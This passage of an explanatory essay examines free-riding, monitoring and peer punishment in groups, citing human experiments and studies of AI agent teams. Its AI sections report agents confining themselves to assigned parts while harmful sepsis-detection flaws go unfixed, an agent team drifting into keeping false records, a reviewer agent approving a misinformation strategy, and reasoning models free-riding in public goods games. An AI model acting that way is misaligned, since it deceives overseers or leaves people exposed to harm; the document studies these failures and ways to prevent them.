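| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +16 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +7 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +11 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +5 | +19 |

Ordinary teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, did 59 points worse than a single agent, while teams of Sonnet 4.6 did only about 1 point worse. Only combining a lead with a document reliably brought teams into the range of single agents, which included single agents given an extra reminder that they were responsible for safety. The lead alone was the next best arrangement, but it helped less with Opus 4.7 and not at all with Opus 4.1.

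Other reasonable measures did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had coders review one another's work, gave each coder a separate reviewer, and had the manager review everything. They repeated all three with reviewers told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped teams of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat.

The most informative failure came when the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety and should fix any problem it saw. Each coder then had much the same duty as the safety lead, but shared it with seven others. The six authors were in a similar situation. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not work reliably either. The manager may have had too little power to fulfill its responsibility, because it could read the program's files but not edit them, and it depended on coders to notice problems.

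To find out what the lead changed, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run had tested the complete program on real data, had noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and had tried to fix this. Sonnet had to support each positive answer with a quotation. Agents in teams often kept to their assigned parts, even when they saw harm that a single agent would have tried to correct. Strange Loop Canon's commentary *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar case, in which a team of agents drifted into keeping false records and a single agent in the same scenario did not. It suggests that the agents disliked going beyond their job descriptions.

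This is not free-riding, since an agent that finishes its assigned part has made its full contribution. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, because an agent that rewrites other people's files without permission can do damage. But a record of contributions would have shown eight completed parts and no one at fault.

Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it together accounted for 84 percent of the difference in safety between single agents and ordinary teams. In 1,054 runs across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams. The difference was only 3.9 points among runs that matched on whether anyone had done each of these things.

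| Compared with an ordinary team | Single agent | Safety lead | Safety document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cases caught, in points | 24.1 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Remaining after allowing for the three behaviours | 3.9 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Share accounted for | 84% | 76% | 6% | 62% |

Having a lead seems to have worked by getting someone to test the whole program and repair it. The document had little effect on this testing and repair, and the researchers think it made each coder more cautious within its own part. That would explain why the lead and the document worked well together.

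The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the effect of the lead on safety is causal. But they only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program, so the 84 percent estimate does not prove that testing and fixing affected safety. A run that was going well for other reasons might also have included more fixes. The estimate also cannot show whether teams failed mainly by not noticing harm or by not acting on it, because an agent could only fix a problem it had found.

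### Where the evidence is weaker

The results of Srinivasan and colleagues' second software task give less support to naming an owner. Agents wrote a program that chose 50 news articles to recommend, and the articles that attracted the most views were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task but the smallest on this one, so how a model behaves alone or in one kind of team is a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

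On average, a safety lead improved the recommendations by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The safety document improved them by 5.3 points, and the lead and document together improved them by 8.5, out of a total gap of 12.4. Testing, finding harm and fixing it accounted for 16 percent of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent in the sepsis task. A lead can only fix the harm it notices, and misinformation in a list of articles may be harder to recognise as harm than a missed case of sepsis.

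The researchers also retested the consulting tasks. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than single agents, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agents'. Combining a lead with a document worked best. There was also some gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, and smaller gaps with the other models.

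All these experiments with leads used Anthropic's Claude models. Shen and colleagues had found no comparable gap with two OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence about teamwork because GPT-4.1 gave unethical advice even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send one another properly formatted emails. Better training can also shrink the gap without any change to the team. In Shen and colleagues' versions of the tasks, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated it in consulting and sepsis treatment, though not in news recommendation.

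### If the owner fails

Relying on one person is risky if the others stop paying attention. In the volunteer's dilemma, the six authors fail to call 14 percent of the time when they don't coordinate. If naming an owner means that the other five do nothing, it helps only if she forgets less often than that. She has to be more reliable still when acting is easy and the matter is serious. If making the call were only a hundredth as bad for each author as nobody calling, the uncoordinated group would fail about once in 250 times, and an owner who forgot once in 100 would be worse than no owner.

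A deputy could reduce this risk. If the owner fails 10 percent of the time and a deputy who checks on her also fails 10 percent of the time, independently, the task goes undone only once in 100. But if the deputy assumes that the owner has acted, and she assumes that he will catch anything she misses, they again face a volunteer's dilemma, now with two people. The reviewer who approved the misinformation strategy in Shen and colleagues' experiment was a second checker of this kind.

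It is unclear how much members relax when someone else seems responsible. In one version of Darley and Latané's experiment, the other witness said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard this still reported the seizure, in an average of 60 seconds. But five is a very small sample, and nobody had put the other witness in charge. In the sepsis task, adding a lead improved the results for four of the five models, so the lead's contribution must have outweighed any slackening by the other coders. Srinivasan and colleagues reported only whether any agent in a team had tested the program, so we can't tell whether the others tested less.

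An owner can also have too much to do. The author who makes one call gives up 2 minutes, but if her colleagues bring her every problem, the burden of another call may eventually outweigh what a correct page is worth to her. Taking turns would spread the burden. With six authors, each would receive an average benefit of 9.7 minutes per error, compared with 8 for an author who always made the call. However, everyone would have to know whose turn it was, and each new owner might not know what the last one had left unfinished.

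A group also cannot name an owner for a task it has not foreseen. The authors had assigned every chapter but had not expected a wrong figure to reach the printer. They could have covered it by making one person responsible for the whole report, as the safety lead was for the whole sepsis program. But the more that person is responsible for, the more she has to check, and the less likely she is to notice a single wrong figure in time.

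## The case for commitment over surveillance

Whoever is responsible for a whole report has to rely on the other authors to check their own sections properly when nobody is looking. Advocates of commitment think that most people will do this if they value the work or their colleagues, and that watching them can make them care less.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made this argument to other economists in the 1990s. He accepted their usual assumption that closer monitoring makes people work harder because they are more likely to be caught shirking. But he argued that it can also weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a job for its own sake or out of loyalty. Economists call this effect crowding out. If the loss of motivation outweighs the fear of being caught, people work less under closer monitoring.

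### How checking can weaken a motive

Suppose the editor of the six-author report starts logging how long each author spends checking her section, and requires at least 2 hours. A proper check takes 5 hours, and one author has always done it properly because she wants the report to be right.

She learns from the new rule that the editor thinks she might otherwise skip the check. If she did it partly to deserve his trust, she now has less reason to go on. Checking also becomes an obligation to the editor rather than a gift to her colleagues, and after 2 hours she has done what he requires in exchange for being left alone. She may also infer from the number that the others probably do 2 hours, and many people want to give no more than others give. She can therefore drop 3 hours of checking without breaking the rule or feeling that she has let anyone down.

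To avoid this, an editor would need to know which of these reactions the author was having. If she resents the distrust, it might help to explain the rule or apply it to the editor's own work too. If she has merely taken 2 hours as the norm, he could ask for 5.

### A minimum that lowered the average

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game. The agent started with 120 points and decided how many to give the principal, who received 2 points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave her free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. A selfish agent gives nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one is required, so a principal who expects selfishness should always require one.

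With a minimum of 5, agents gave about 25 points on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if he imposed the minimum. He therefore earned about 50 points by trusting them and about 24 by imposing a minimum that guaranteed him 10. With a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points on average if left free and 17.5 if controlled. The difference was small enough to be chance only with a minimum of 20, presumably because agents had less voluntary giving to withdraw.

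Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the principal's decision as a sign of distrust. Another version of the game supports this explanation. When the experimenters fixed a minimum of 10, so that it revealed nothing about the principal's opinion, agents gave more than when a principal imposed the same minimum. If agents had simply treated the minimum as the norm, it should not have mattered who set it.

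Later experiments gave principals less reason to leave agents uncontrolled. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and two colleagues ran four replications of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 subjects in all. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the drop was usually too small to make setting a minimum a clear mistake for the principal. In another variant, the two sides first reached an informal agreement, and control no longer reduced what agents gave if the minimum bound both. Six authors who agree to log one another's checking may therefore react differently from six whose editor logs theirs.

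The game also differs from accountability tracking in that the principal removed some of the agent's options, whereas a record leaves a member free to do too little and answer for it afterwards. Tracking might therefore offend people less, or it might offend them more because it continues all day.

### Behind the curtain

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied what people do when managers can watch them all day at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across floors the length of several football fields. Three students took jobs on the assembly lines without telling their co-workers that they were researchers.

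The students' co-workers soon taught them the official procedure for each job, to use when a manager or customer came into view, and a faster one to use otherwise. One student judged the operators' way of applying bar-code stickers, for example, to be at least four times as fast as the prescribed one. Lookouts warned the line when visitors approached, helped by the managers' brightly coloured hats. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, because an operator who tried to explain a better method risked a reprimand and lacked the data to make her case. Visibility did not produce accurate records either. One student noticed that the man who filled in the hourly output board kept writing 240 without looking at the computer's count.

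When Bernstein had a curtain hung between two lines for an experiment, an operator said that workers would be more productive if curtains surrounded the whole line. He tested her idea by curtaining off two randomly chosen lines, each with a day crew and a night crew, for five months while the other lines stayed open.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216 | 240 |
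| Other lines | 219 | 218 |
| Curtained crews that began on days | 215 | 238 |
| Curtained crews that began on nights | 217 | 242 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or 11 to 12 percent. The gain was 7 or 8 percent in estimates that allowed for lasting differences between lines. The night crews improved as much as the day crews, even though they believed the curtains were there for something the day crews were doing. This suggests that workers did not improve just because they knew a researcher was studying them. Only two lines had curtains, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

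The factory Bernstein studied paid a flat rate per shift, so the operators earned nothing extra by working faster. They seem to have taken pride in out-producing other lines, which fits the claim that many people contribute without a reward. But they had not lost this motive when managers watched them, so crowding out explains little of the improvement. While watched, they were following slower instructions and wasting effort on concealment. They attributed the improvement in roughly equal parts to fixing temporary problems themselves, trying new methods, and no longer having to deal with interruptions or hide what they were doing.

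Even with the curtains up, computers still counted each line's output and rejects. Within about a month, analysts had noticed the improvement and people were going inside to see what had changed. Operators could also watch one another more openly than before, since nobody had to pretend. Bernstein's experiment is consistent with Mas and Moretti's finding that cashiers sped up in view of productive colleagues. His findings support hiding methods from managers while recording results. We can't tell from them what would happen if one operator used the curtain to rest, because a count of the line's output would not single her out.

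### Callers who could cheat

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tests more directly how people behave when checks become rarer. The researchers worked with a company whose employees phoned potential donors for a non-profit organisation. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back some of the supposed donors to catch false claims. It secretly varied how often it did so in an experiment that covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

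Many callers made more false claims when there were fewer checks, as the standard economic model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not. Those who did, whom Nagin and colleagues call "rational cheaters", tended to think that the company treated its employees unfairly and did not care about them.

Advocates of visibility can point out that cutting checks increased cheating, and that a company that trusted everybody would have paid for many pledges nobody had made. But the checks made no difference to a large part of the workforce, which advocates of commitment can cite in reply. These callers were not necessarily honest, since someone who cheats at a steady rate, or doesn't notice that checks have become rarer, would not respond either.

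The experiment also could not detect crowding out, because the company did not announce the changes. Callers could only infer them from how often the company challenged their claims, so they had no new reason to feel trusted or distrusted. The experiment therefore measured the effect of fear of detection alone, which complements Kosfeld and Falk's game, where the principal openly set the minimum.

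If the link with fair treatment is causal, an employer could reduce cheating by treating people better. But someone who already cheats has a motive to think badly of her employer, which could also explain the link.

### Electronic monitoring at work

Software and sensors have made it cheap to track people continuously. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Cornelius König reviewed research on such monitoring in 2025 and found little sign that it improved performance. Reviewers have linked it more consistently to stress. Much of this research compares workplaces that also differ in other ways, but several recent experiments assigned monitoring at random.

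Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, studied surveillance in an online labour market. They grouped workers by past productivity, then varied whether the workers were under surveillance and whether they received an explanation based on that productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but workers produced significantly less when it began or ended without explanation. Resentment of being watched would not explain the drop when surveillance ended, so the result suggests that people also care about how an employer justifies its decisions.

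The difficulty of the work may matter too. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, introduced a control into an existing working relationship with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The University of Fribourg's *Working Paper 522 is out now* (2021), a summary of an earlier version, reports that average performance fell, mainly on challenging tasks and especially among people with strong intrinsic motivation. Performance also became more uniform, with fewer high performers. Carefully checking a difficult section of a report resembles these challenging tasks more than shouting or pumping air does, so the gains psychologists obtained by making effort on simple tasks identifiable may not carry over to it.

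Monitoring did improve performance in a Chinese car factory. In *Money or Monitoring* (2025), Cai, Luo and Wang randomly varied how closely the firm monitored new employees and how large a signing bonus they received. Closely monitored employees earned better evaluations from their managers, but more of them quit. Larger bonuses made people work longer hours and quit less often, but didn't significantly improve their performance. Monitoring may have worked better here than on Mechanical Turk partly because new employees had no established trust for it to damage. Managers may also have given better ratings to people they had watched more, whether or not those people worked better.

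The strongest recent evidence for the commitment view comes from a large German bakery chain that dropped some of the checklists it used to monitor its shops. Workers disliked the checklists. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked workers and managers how useful each list was and how much time it took. The firm then randomly selected half of its shops and dropped two of the worst-rated lists there. Sales rose in those shops, by 2 to 3 percent according to Friebel and colleagues' 2023 version of the work, and far fewer shop managers left. Measurable workplace problems did not increase.

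RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports that employees felt more trusted and more committed after a tedious form was dropped. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust rose from 5.2 to 5.5 and commitment from 4.8 to 5.1. The researchers found no sign that staff spent more time on production, so the time saved does not appear to explain the rise in sales. The gains in trust and commitment were small, and there is no proof that they caused the rise either.

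Dropping the lists also helped only in shops where regional managers had predicted, before the draw, that it would. It made little difference in the others. Friebel and colleagues had deliberately chosen lists that people considered nearly worthless, so the experiment doesn't support abandoning useful ones. The chain later abolished a checklist that staff found demeaning but kept one that helped them coordinate production.

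### Choosing members who care

A group can also build commitment by admitting only people who share its aim, and it then has less need to watch them. It can strengthen that commitment by giving members meaningful work and time together. Karau and Williams found little loafing under these conditions. In Bernstein's study, operators working behind curtains taught themselves their neighbours' jobs and said the line had come to feel more like a team.

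Selection has to be very accurate, though, because a few free-riders can lead contributors to cut back. Among Fischbacher and Gächter's students, 23 percent were free-riders. A group of six drawn at random from such a population would have a 21 percent chance of containing none. If an interview rejected 80 percent of free-riders and 10 percent of everyone else, about 6 percent of those admitted would still be free-riders, and almost a third of six-member groups would contain at least one. Real interviews may be less accurate, since someone who intends to free-ride has a strong reason to sound enthusiastic.

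If a group relies on trust and keeps no records, a free-rider who got through the interview could also stay for a long time before anyone noticed. A reputation for never checking might then attract more free-riders. Caring about the result doesn't ensure that people act either, as Darley and Latané's seizure experiment showed.

Surveillance also affects who stays. Quits rose in the car factory when monitoring increased, and fell among the bakery's managers when it was reduced. If the people who leave had hoped to slack, monitoring improves the group beyond its effect on anyone's effort. But if they are skilled people with other offers who find monitoring insulting, the group loses the members it least needed to watch. A firm can't tell which is happening from the number of resignations alone, so it would have to compare the earlier work of those who left with that of those who stayed.

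### Detection or trust

Under the editor's 2-hour rule, an author who used to skip the check now does 2 hours more, and a careful author who settles for the minimum does 3 hours less. If only one of the six had been skipping it, the rule would reduce the total work if even one careful author cut back to the minimum. If three had been skipping it, the rule would add 6 hours, and all three careful authors would have to cut back before the total fell. More generally, tracking increases a group's work if the share of members who respond to detection, multiplied by what each adds, exceeds the share who respond to distrust, multiplied by what each withdraws.

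The visibility and commitment views therefore disagree mainly about the sizes of these two shares, which are hard to infer from average effects. Kala and Lyons found no average effect, which could mean that hardly anyone in the workforce cares about surveillance, or that many people work harder and as many others slacken. The spread of performance can help distinguish these cases. It should stay about the same if few people react, and narrow if poor performers improve while good ones settle for the minimum. It narrowed in Herz and Zihlmann's experiment, but the average also fell, so the losses among good performers must have been larger than any gains among poor ones.

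The shares may also change over time. If unfair treatment leads honest callers to cheat, a company that responds to cheating with insulting checks could end up with more cheats. An employer could measure how people respond to detection by varying the checks without announcing it, as the fundraising company did. In the same workforce, it could give different teams different explanations for identical checks to measure how people respond to what the checks imply about them.

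## Will members punish the free-riders that tracking reveals?

A record of who did what changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The fundraising company employed people to check its callers' claims, but a group of equals has to do such work itself. Suppose the six authors' log shows that one of them skipped her check. Another author could confront her, but that would mean an unpleasant conversation and perhaps a lasting grudge. If she then does the check, everyone gets a better report, including the authors who said nothing. A member who contributes to the joint task but leaves the monitoring and punishing to others is a second-order free-rider.

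If enough members punish free-riders on their own, a group may need little more than a reliable log of contributions. Otherwise, it has to arrange enforcement, or free-riders will learn to ignore the log.

### Why each contributor would rather leave it to another

In one round of the public goods game, three contributors end with 24 tokens each and one free-rider ends with 44. Players can then punish one another, and each token a punisher spends removes 3 from her target. The free-rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so losing 15 would make free-riding unprofitable. Suppose one contributor spends 5 tokens to impose this loss, and the free-rider contributes in the next round.

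| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds | Both rounds if nobody punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who punishes | 19 | 32 | 51 | 48 |
| Each of the other contributors | 24 | 32 | 56 | 48 |
| Free-rider | 29 | 32 | 61 | 88 |
| Whole group | 96 | 128 | 224 | 232 |

The punisher does better than if nobody had punished, but 5 tokens worse than the two members who left the punishing to her. This resembles the call to the printer, except that she gains only if the group plays again. In the last round, punishing would cost her 5 tokens and gain her nothing, so a selfish player would not do it, and a free-rider who knows this can safely keep tokens back. Since selfish players will all free-ride in the last round whatever happens, punishing in the round before is pointless too, and the same is true of every earlier round.

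The punishment also destroys 20 tokens, 5 of the punisher's and 15 of the free-rider's. A free-rider who starts contributing adds 12 tokens a round to the group's total, so the group gains overall only if she keeps contributing for at least two rounds.

If people copy whoever earns more, the gap in earnings between punishers and other contributors can eventually undermine punishment, as Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish?*, a review of research on punishment. When most members punish, a few free-riders face many punishers and do badly. Contributors who never punish earn the same as punishers while there is nobody to punish, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. When a free-rider does appear, those who never punish earn slightly more than punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing her. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter anyone, and free-riders displace both kinds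 of contributor. Members could punish those who fail to punish, but that is costly too, and the experiments Sigmund reviewed had found no evidence that people do it.

### What people do when they can punish

People are far more willing to punish than this reasoning implies. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and the maximum of ten cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while the computer reshuffled the others after every round.

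| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | Last round | With punishment | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The last round is the strongest test, because nobody could gain by punishing in it. Even so, 82.5 percent of the players in stable groups contributed everything. Players who had started without punishment also raised their contributions in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had used it, so they must have expected others to punish. They were right to expect it, since in stable groups a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of her earnings. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat credible even when punishers have nothing to gain.

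In their follow-up experiment of 2002, no two players met more than once, so a punisher could only benefit strangers. According to Sigmund, contributions without punishment began at slightly over half of what players had and then fell, whereas contributions with punishment began at close to 60 percent and then rose. But players usually earned less in the rounds with punishment, because they spent so many tokens on punishing.

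### When members punish contributors

Players in these games can punish anyone in their group, not just free-riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player, as in the example above. Half of the cities appear below.

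| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did, and the harshness of this punishment varied only modestly between cities. Antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher, varied much more. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

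Revenge probably explains much of this. Students who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors in the next round. They did not know who had punished them, but a high contributor was a good guess. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) studied a game with more than one stage of punishment and found no antisocial punishment in the first stage. They concluded that in ordinary versions of the game it is mostly pre-emptive retaliation. A log of contributions can also help a resentful free-rider retaliate, because she can infer from it which colleagues are likely to have complained about her.

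Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues could only observe these differences between countries, so something else might explain both the punishment and the low contributions. Low contributions seem less likely to have caused the antisocial punishment, because *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how common cooperation was and found that antisocial punishment became more frequent as cooperation rose.

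In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) reanalysed the data from the 16 cities and found a more encouraging pattern. Students who contributed more received less punishment in 14 of the cities, and the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, showed no clear relationship. But in many cities, contributors were no more likely to punish than free-riders were. A group that recruits hard workers to enforce its rules may therefore find that they leave the punishing to others.

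Whether punishment helps can also depend on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Such punishment undermined contributions in the standard public goods game. When the group's result depended on its lowest contribution, people punished less and the option to punish left them better off.

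Players in most of these experiments punished anonymously, whereas an author who confronts a colleague has to keep working with her. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) suggests that this difference matters. In its field experiment, people reacted no more strongly to serious violations of a norm than to minor ones, whether they confronted the violator or just withheld help. They also worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. Colleagues may therefore be most afraid to confront the worst free-riders.

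### When punishment is worth its cost

Most experiments on punishment change one or two features of the game at a time, so it's hard to tell when the benefits of punishment outweigh the tokens it destroys. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online for 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without. They subtracted the cost of punishment from each group's earnings, then scored the result on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed everything.

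In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent but lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which tested 20 new settings more precisely, contributions rose from 74 to 82 percent and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop small enough to be chance. The average may be poor partly because these players already contributed nearly three-quarters of their tokens without punishment. Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups had contributed less than a fifth, so there was more free-riding for punishment to correct.

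The effect of punishment also varied widely around these averages. In the worst of the 20 settings, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in the best it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81. Luck exaggerates such extremes, and Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about 37 percent of the variation between settings reflected real differences. Still, a statistical model fitted to the first wave predicted 53 percent of the variation in the second. The average forecast of 53 academics predicted 2 percent, and none of the 553 experts and laypeople who made forecasts beat the model. A manager's intuition about whether peer punishment would suit her team is therefore probably unreliable.

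Whether players could talk mattered most. When the researchers scrambled the data on this feature, the model's errors grew by 60 percent, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could chat, perhaps because they could agree on expectations and then seldom had to punish. Showing players one another's earnings and penalties weakened this benefit. Alsobay and colleagues could not explain why, but a group that keeps a log might do better to publish contributions and leave out pay and fines. The price and strength of punishment, which earlier researchers had studied closely, hardly improved the predictions.

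### A fund that members pay in advance

A group can also hire someone to punish free-riders, much like the specialised monitor of Alchian and Demsetz. Suppose each of four players pays a fee of 1 token a round into a fund. The fund takes 15 tokens from anyone who keeps her 20 tokens instead of contributing them, and 5 from anyone who doesn't pay the fee. If all four contribute and pay the fee, each ends with 31 tokens. A player who contributes but skips the fee ends with 27, and one who pays the fee but doesn't contribute ends with 28. Both kinds of free-riding therefore leave a player worse off, as long as the fund can afford to operate.

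A punishment fund has to collect its fee before anyone knows whether there will be free-riders, so the list of payments immediately identifies the second-order free-riders, who don't pay for punishment. Under peer punishment, members who would never punish look just like the others until somebody free-rides.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared the two arrangements in a model where players imitate successful strategies. The fund prevailed if it also punished members who did not pay for it. Otherwise peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation was less stable. Neither arrangement took hold unless players could stay out of the joint project. When free-riders are common, the project is not worth joining, so players leave, and a few contributors can then restart it without being outnumbered.

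The fund's weakness is that it costs the group 4 tokens every round, even if nobody misbehaves. The punishment in the first example destroyed 20 tokens once, so if a group needs such a punishment less than once in five rounds, punishing one another is cheaper. Someone also has to set up the fund, and members who wait for others to do so are also free-riding.

### Letting members choose their rules

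In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose before every round between a group that could punish and reward its members and one that could not. At first, most chose the group without sanctions. By the end, 93 percent had chosen the group with sanctions (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025), and contributions there had almost reached the maximum. Seven laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants. Five reproduced the result, and the other two found weaker evidence for it.

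This result seems to favor punishment much more than Alsobay and colleagues' averages do. Their players had no say in whether their game allowed punishment, while members who join a group because of its rules have accepted in advance that others may punish them. The people who moved could also see which group was doing better. And once nearly everyone contributes, there is little left to punish, so a second-order free-rider saves almost nothing by leaving the punishing to others. But the result is of limited use to a team whose members can't leave.

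A member can sometimes punish at no cost to herself. In an experiment that Sigmund describes, players alternated between a public goods game and a game in which they could give one another money. A player who refused to give to a known free-rider hurt him and saved her own money. With this option, players used costly punishment less and aimed it more accurately at free-riders, and contributions rose further than with costly punishment alone. A team that writes reports could similarly leave a careless colleague out of the next one. The team would need a record it trusted, but nobody would have to confront her.

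### Monitors who answer to the members

Communities that share a pasture or an irrigation canal have faced this problem for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In those that lasted, the monitors were usually users of the resource or answered to the users, and they often had a personal incentive to monitor. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. If the punisher in the first example kept half of the 15 tokens she took away, she would gain 2.5 tokens instead of losing 5.

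Other communities made monitoring almost effortless. Where farmers took turns drawing water, the next in line was already waiting at the canal and would notice if his neighbour ran over time. He watched for his own sake, but everyone further down the canal also benefited.

A monitor who keeps part of the fines has a motive to accuse innocent people, which is one reason to make monitors answer to the users. Successful communities also tended to start with a small penalty and raise it for serious or repeated offences. A small fine shows an offender that others have noticed, without turning someone who broke a rule in a bad season against the arrangement. It also gives the offender less reason to retaliate, does less harm if the evidence was wrong, and reassures people who contribute only as long as others do. But it won't deter someone who plans to cheat once and leave.

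Ostrom's evidence consists of case studies, including some of communities that failed. The communities that lasted had other advantages, such as families who expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, so her cases can't show how much the monitors and small fines contributed. Colleagues on a three-month project have much less reason to maintain such a system.

### AI agents that choose their own rules

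In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave AI agents the same choice between groups. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish others. Each token spent gave another agent 1 token or took away 3. The agents could not talk to each other, and their labels changed every round.

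The researchers compared four conventional models with models trained to reason at length before answering. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Without punishment, each agent would earn 40 tokens a round if none contributed and 52 if all contributed everything.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
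| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and none of their agents free-rode. o1-mini's stated reasoning was that, without sanctions, it would earn the most by contributing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can make models less cooperative.

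Their figures for o3-mini complicate this, because the model contributed more on average when it reasoned more, although its behaviour also became more erratic. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting, so those results are weak evidence. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from GPT-4o in more than the length of their reasoning.

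Punishment also lowers the group's earnings, because each token spent on it destroys 4 in total, whereas rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's but earned less, because punishment used up about 4 tokens per agent per round, while GPT-4o's agents hardly punished at all. The agents running o3-mini at its highest setting earned less than they would have if they had contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished one another. Every model spent more on rewards than on punishment, whereas people in the original experiment did the opposite.

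These findings are about models from early 2025. In Malenfant's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol chose according to its own payoff, but Fable 5 usually spent resources to uncover dangers in other agents' cases, even at a net loss. A model that can work out the selfish choice therefore does not necessarily make it. Malenfant's agents could not punish anyone, so his results don't show whether either model would spend resources to enforce a rule.

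### What would settle the question

The most useful test would take working teams that already keep a log everyone trusts and randomly assign each team a rule for who may penalise shortfalls. In some teams nobody could, in others any member could penalise a colleague openly and at her own expense, and in the rest an officer paid from members' dues would do it. The researchers would compare what each team produced, minus the time and money spent on enforcement, and count how often a member saw a shortfall in the log and did nothing.

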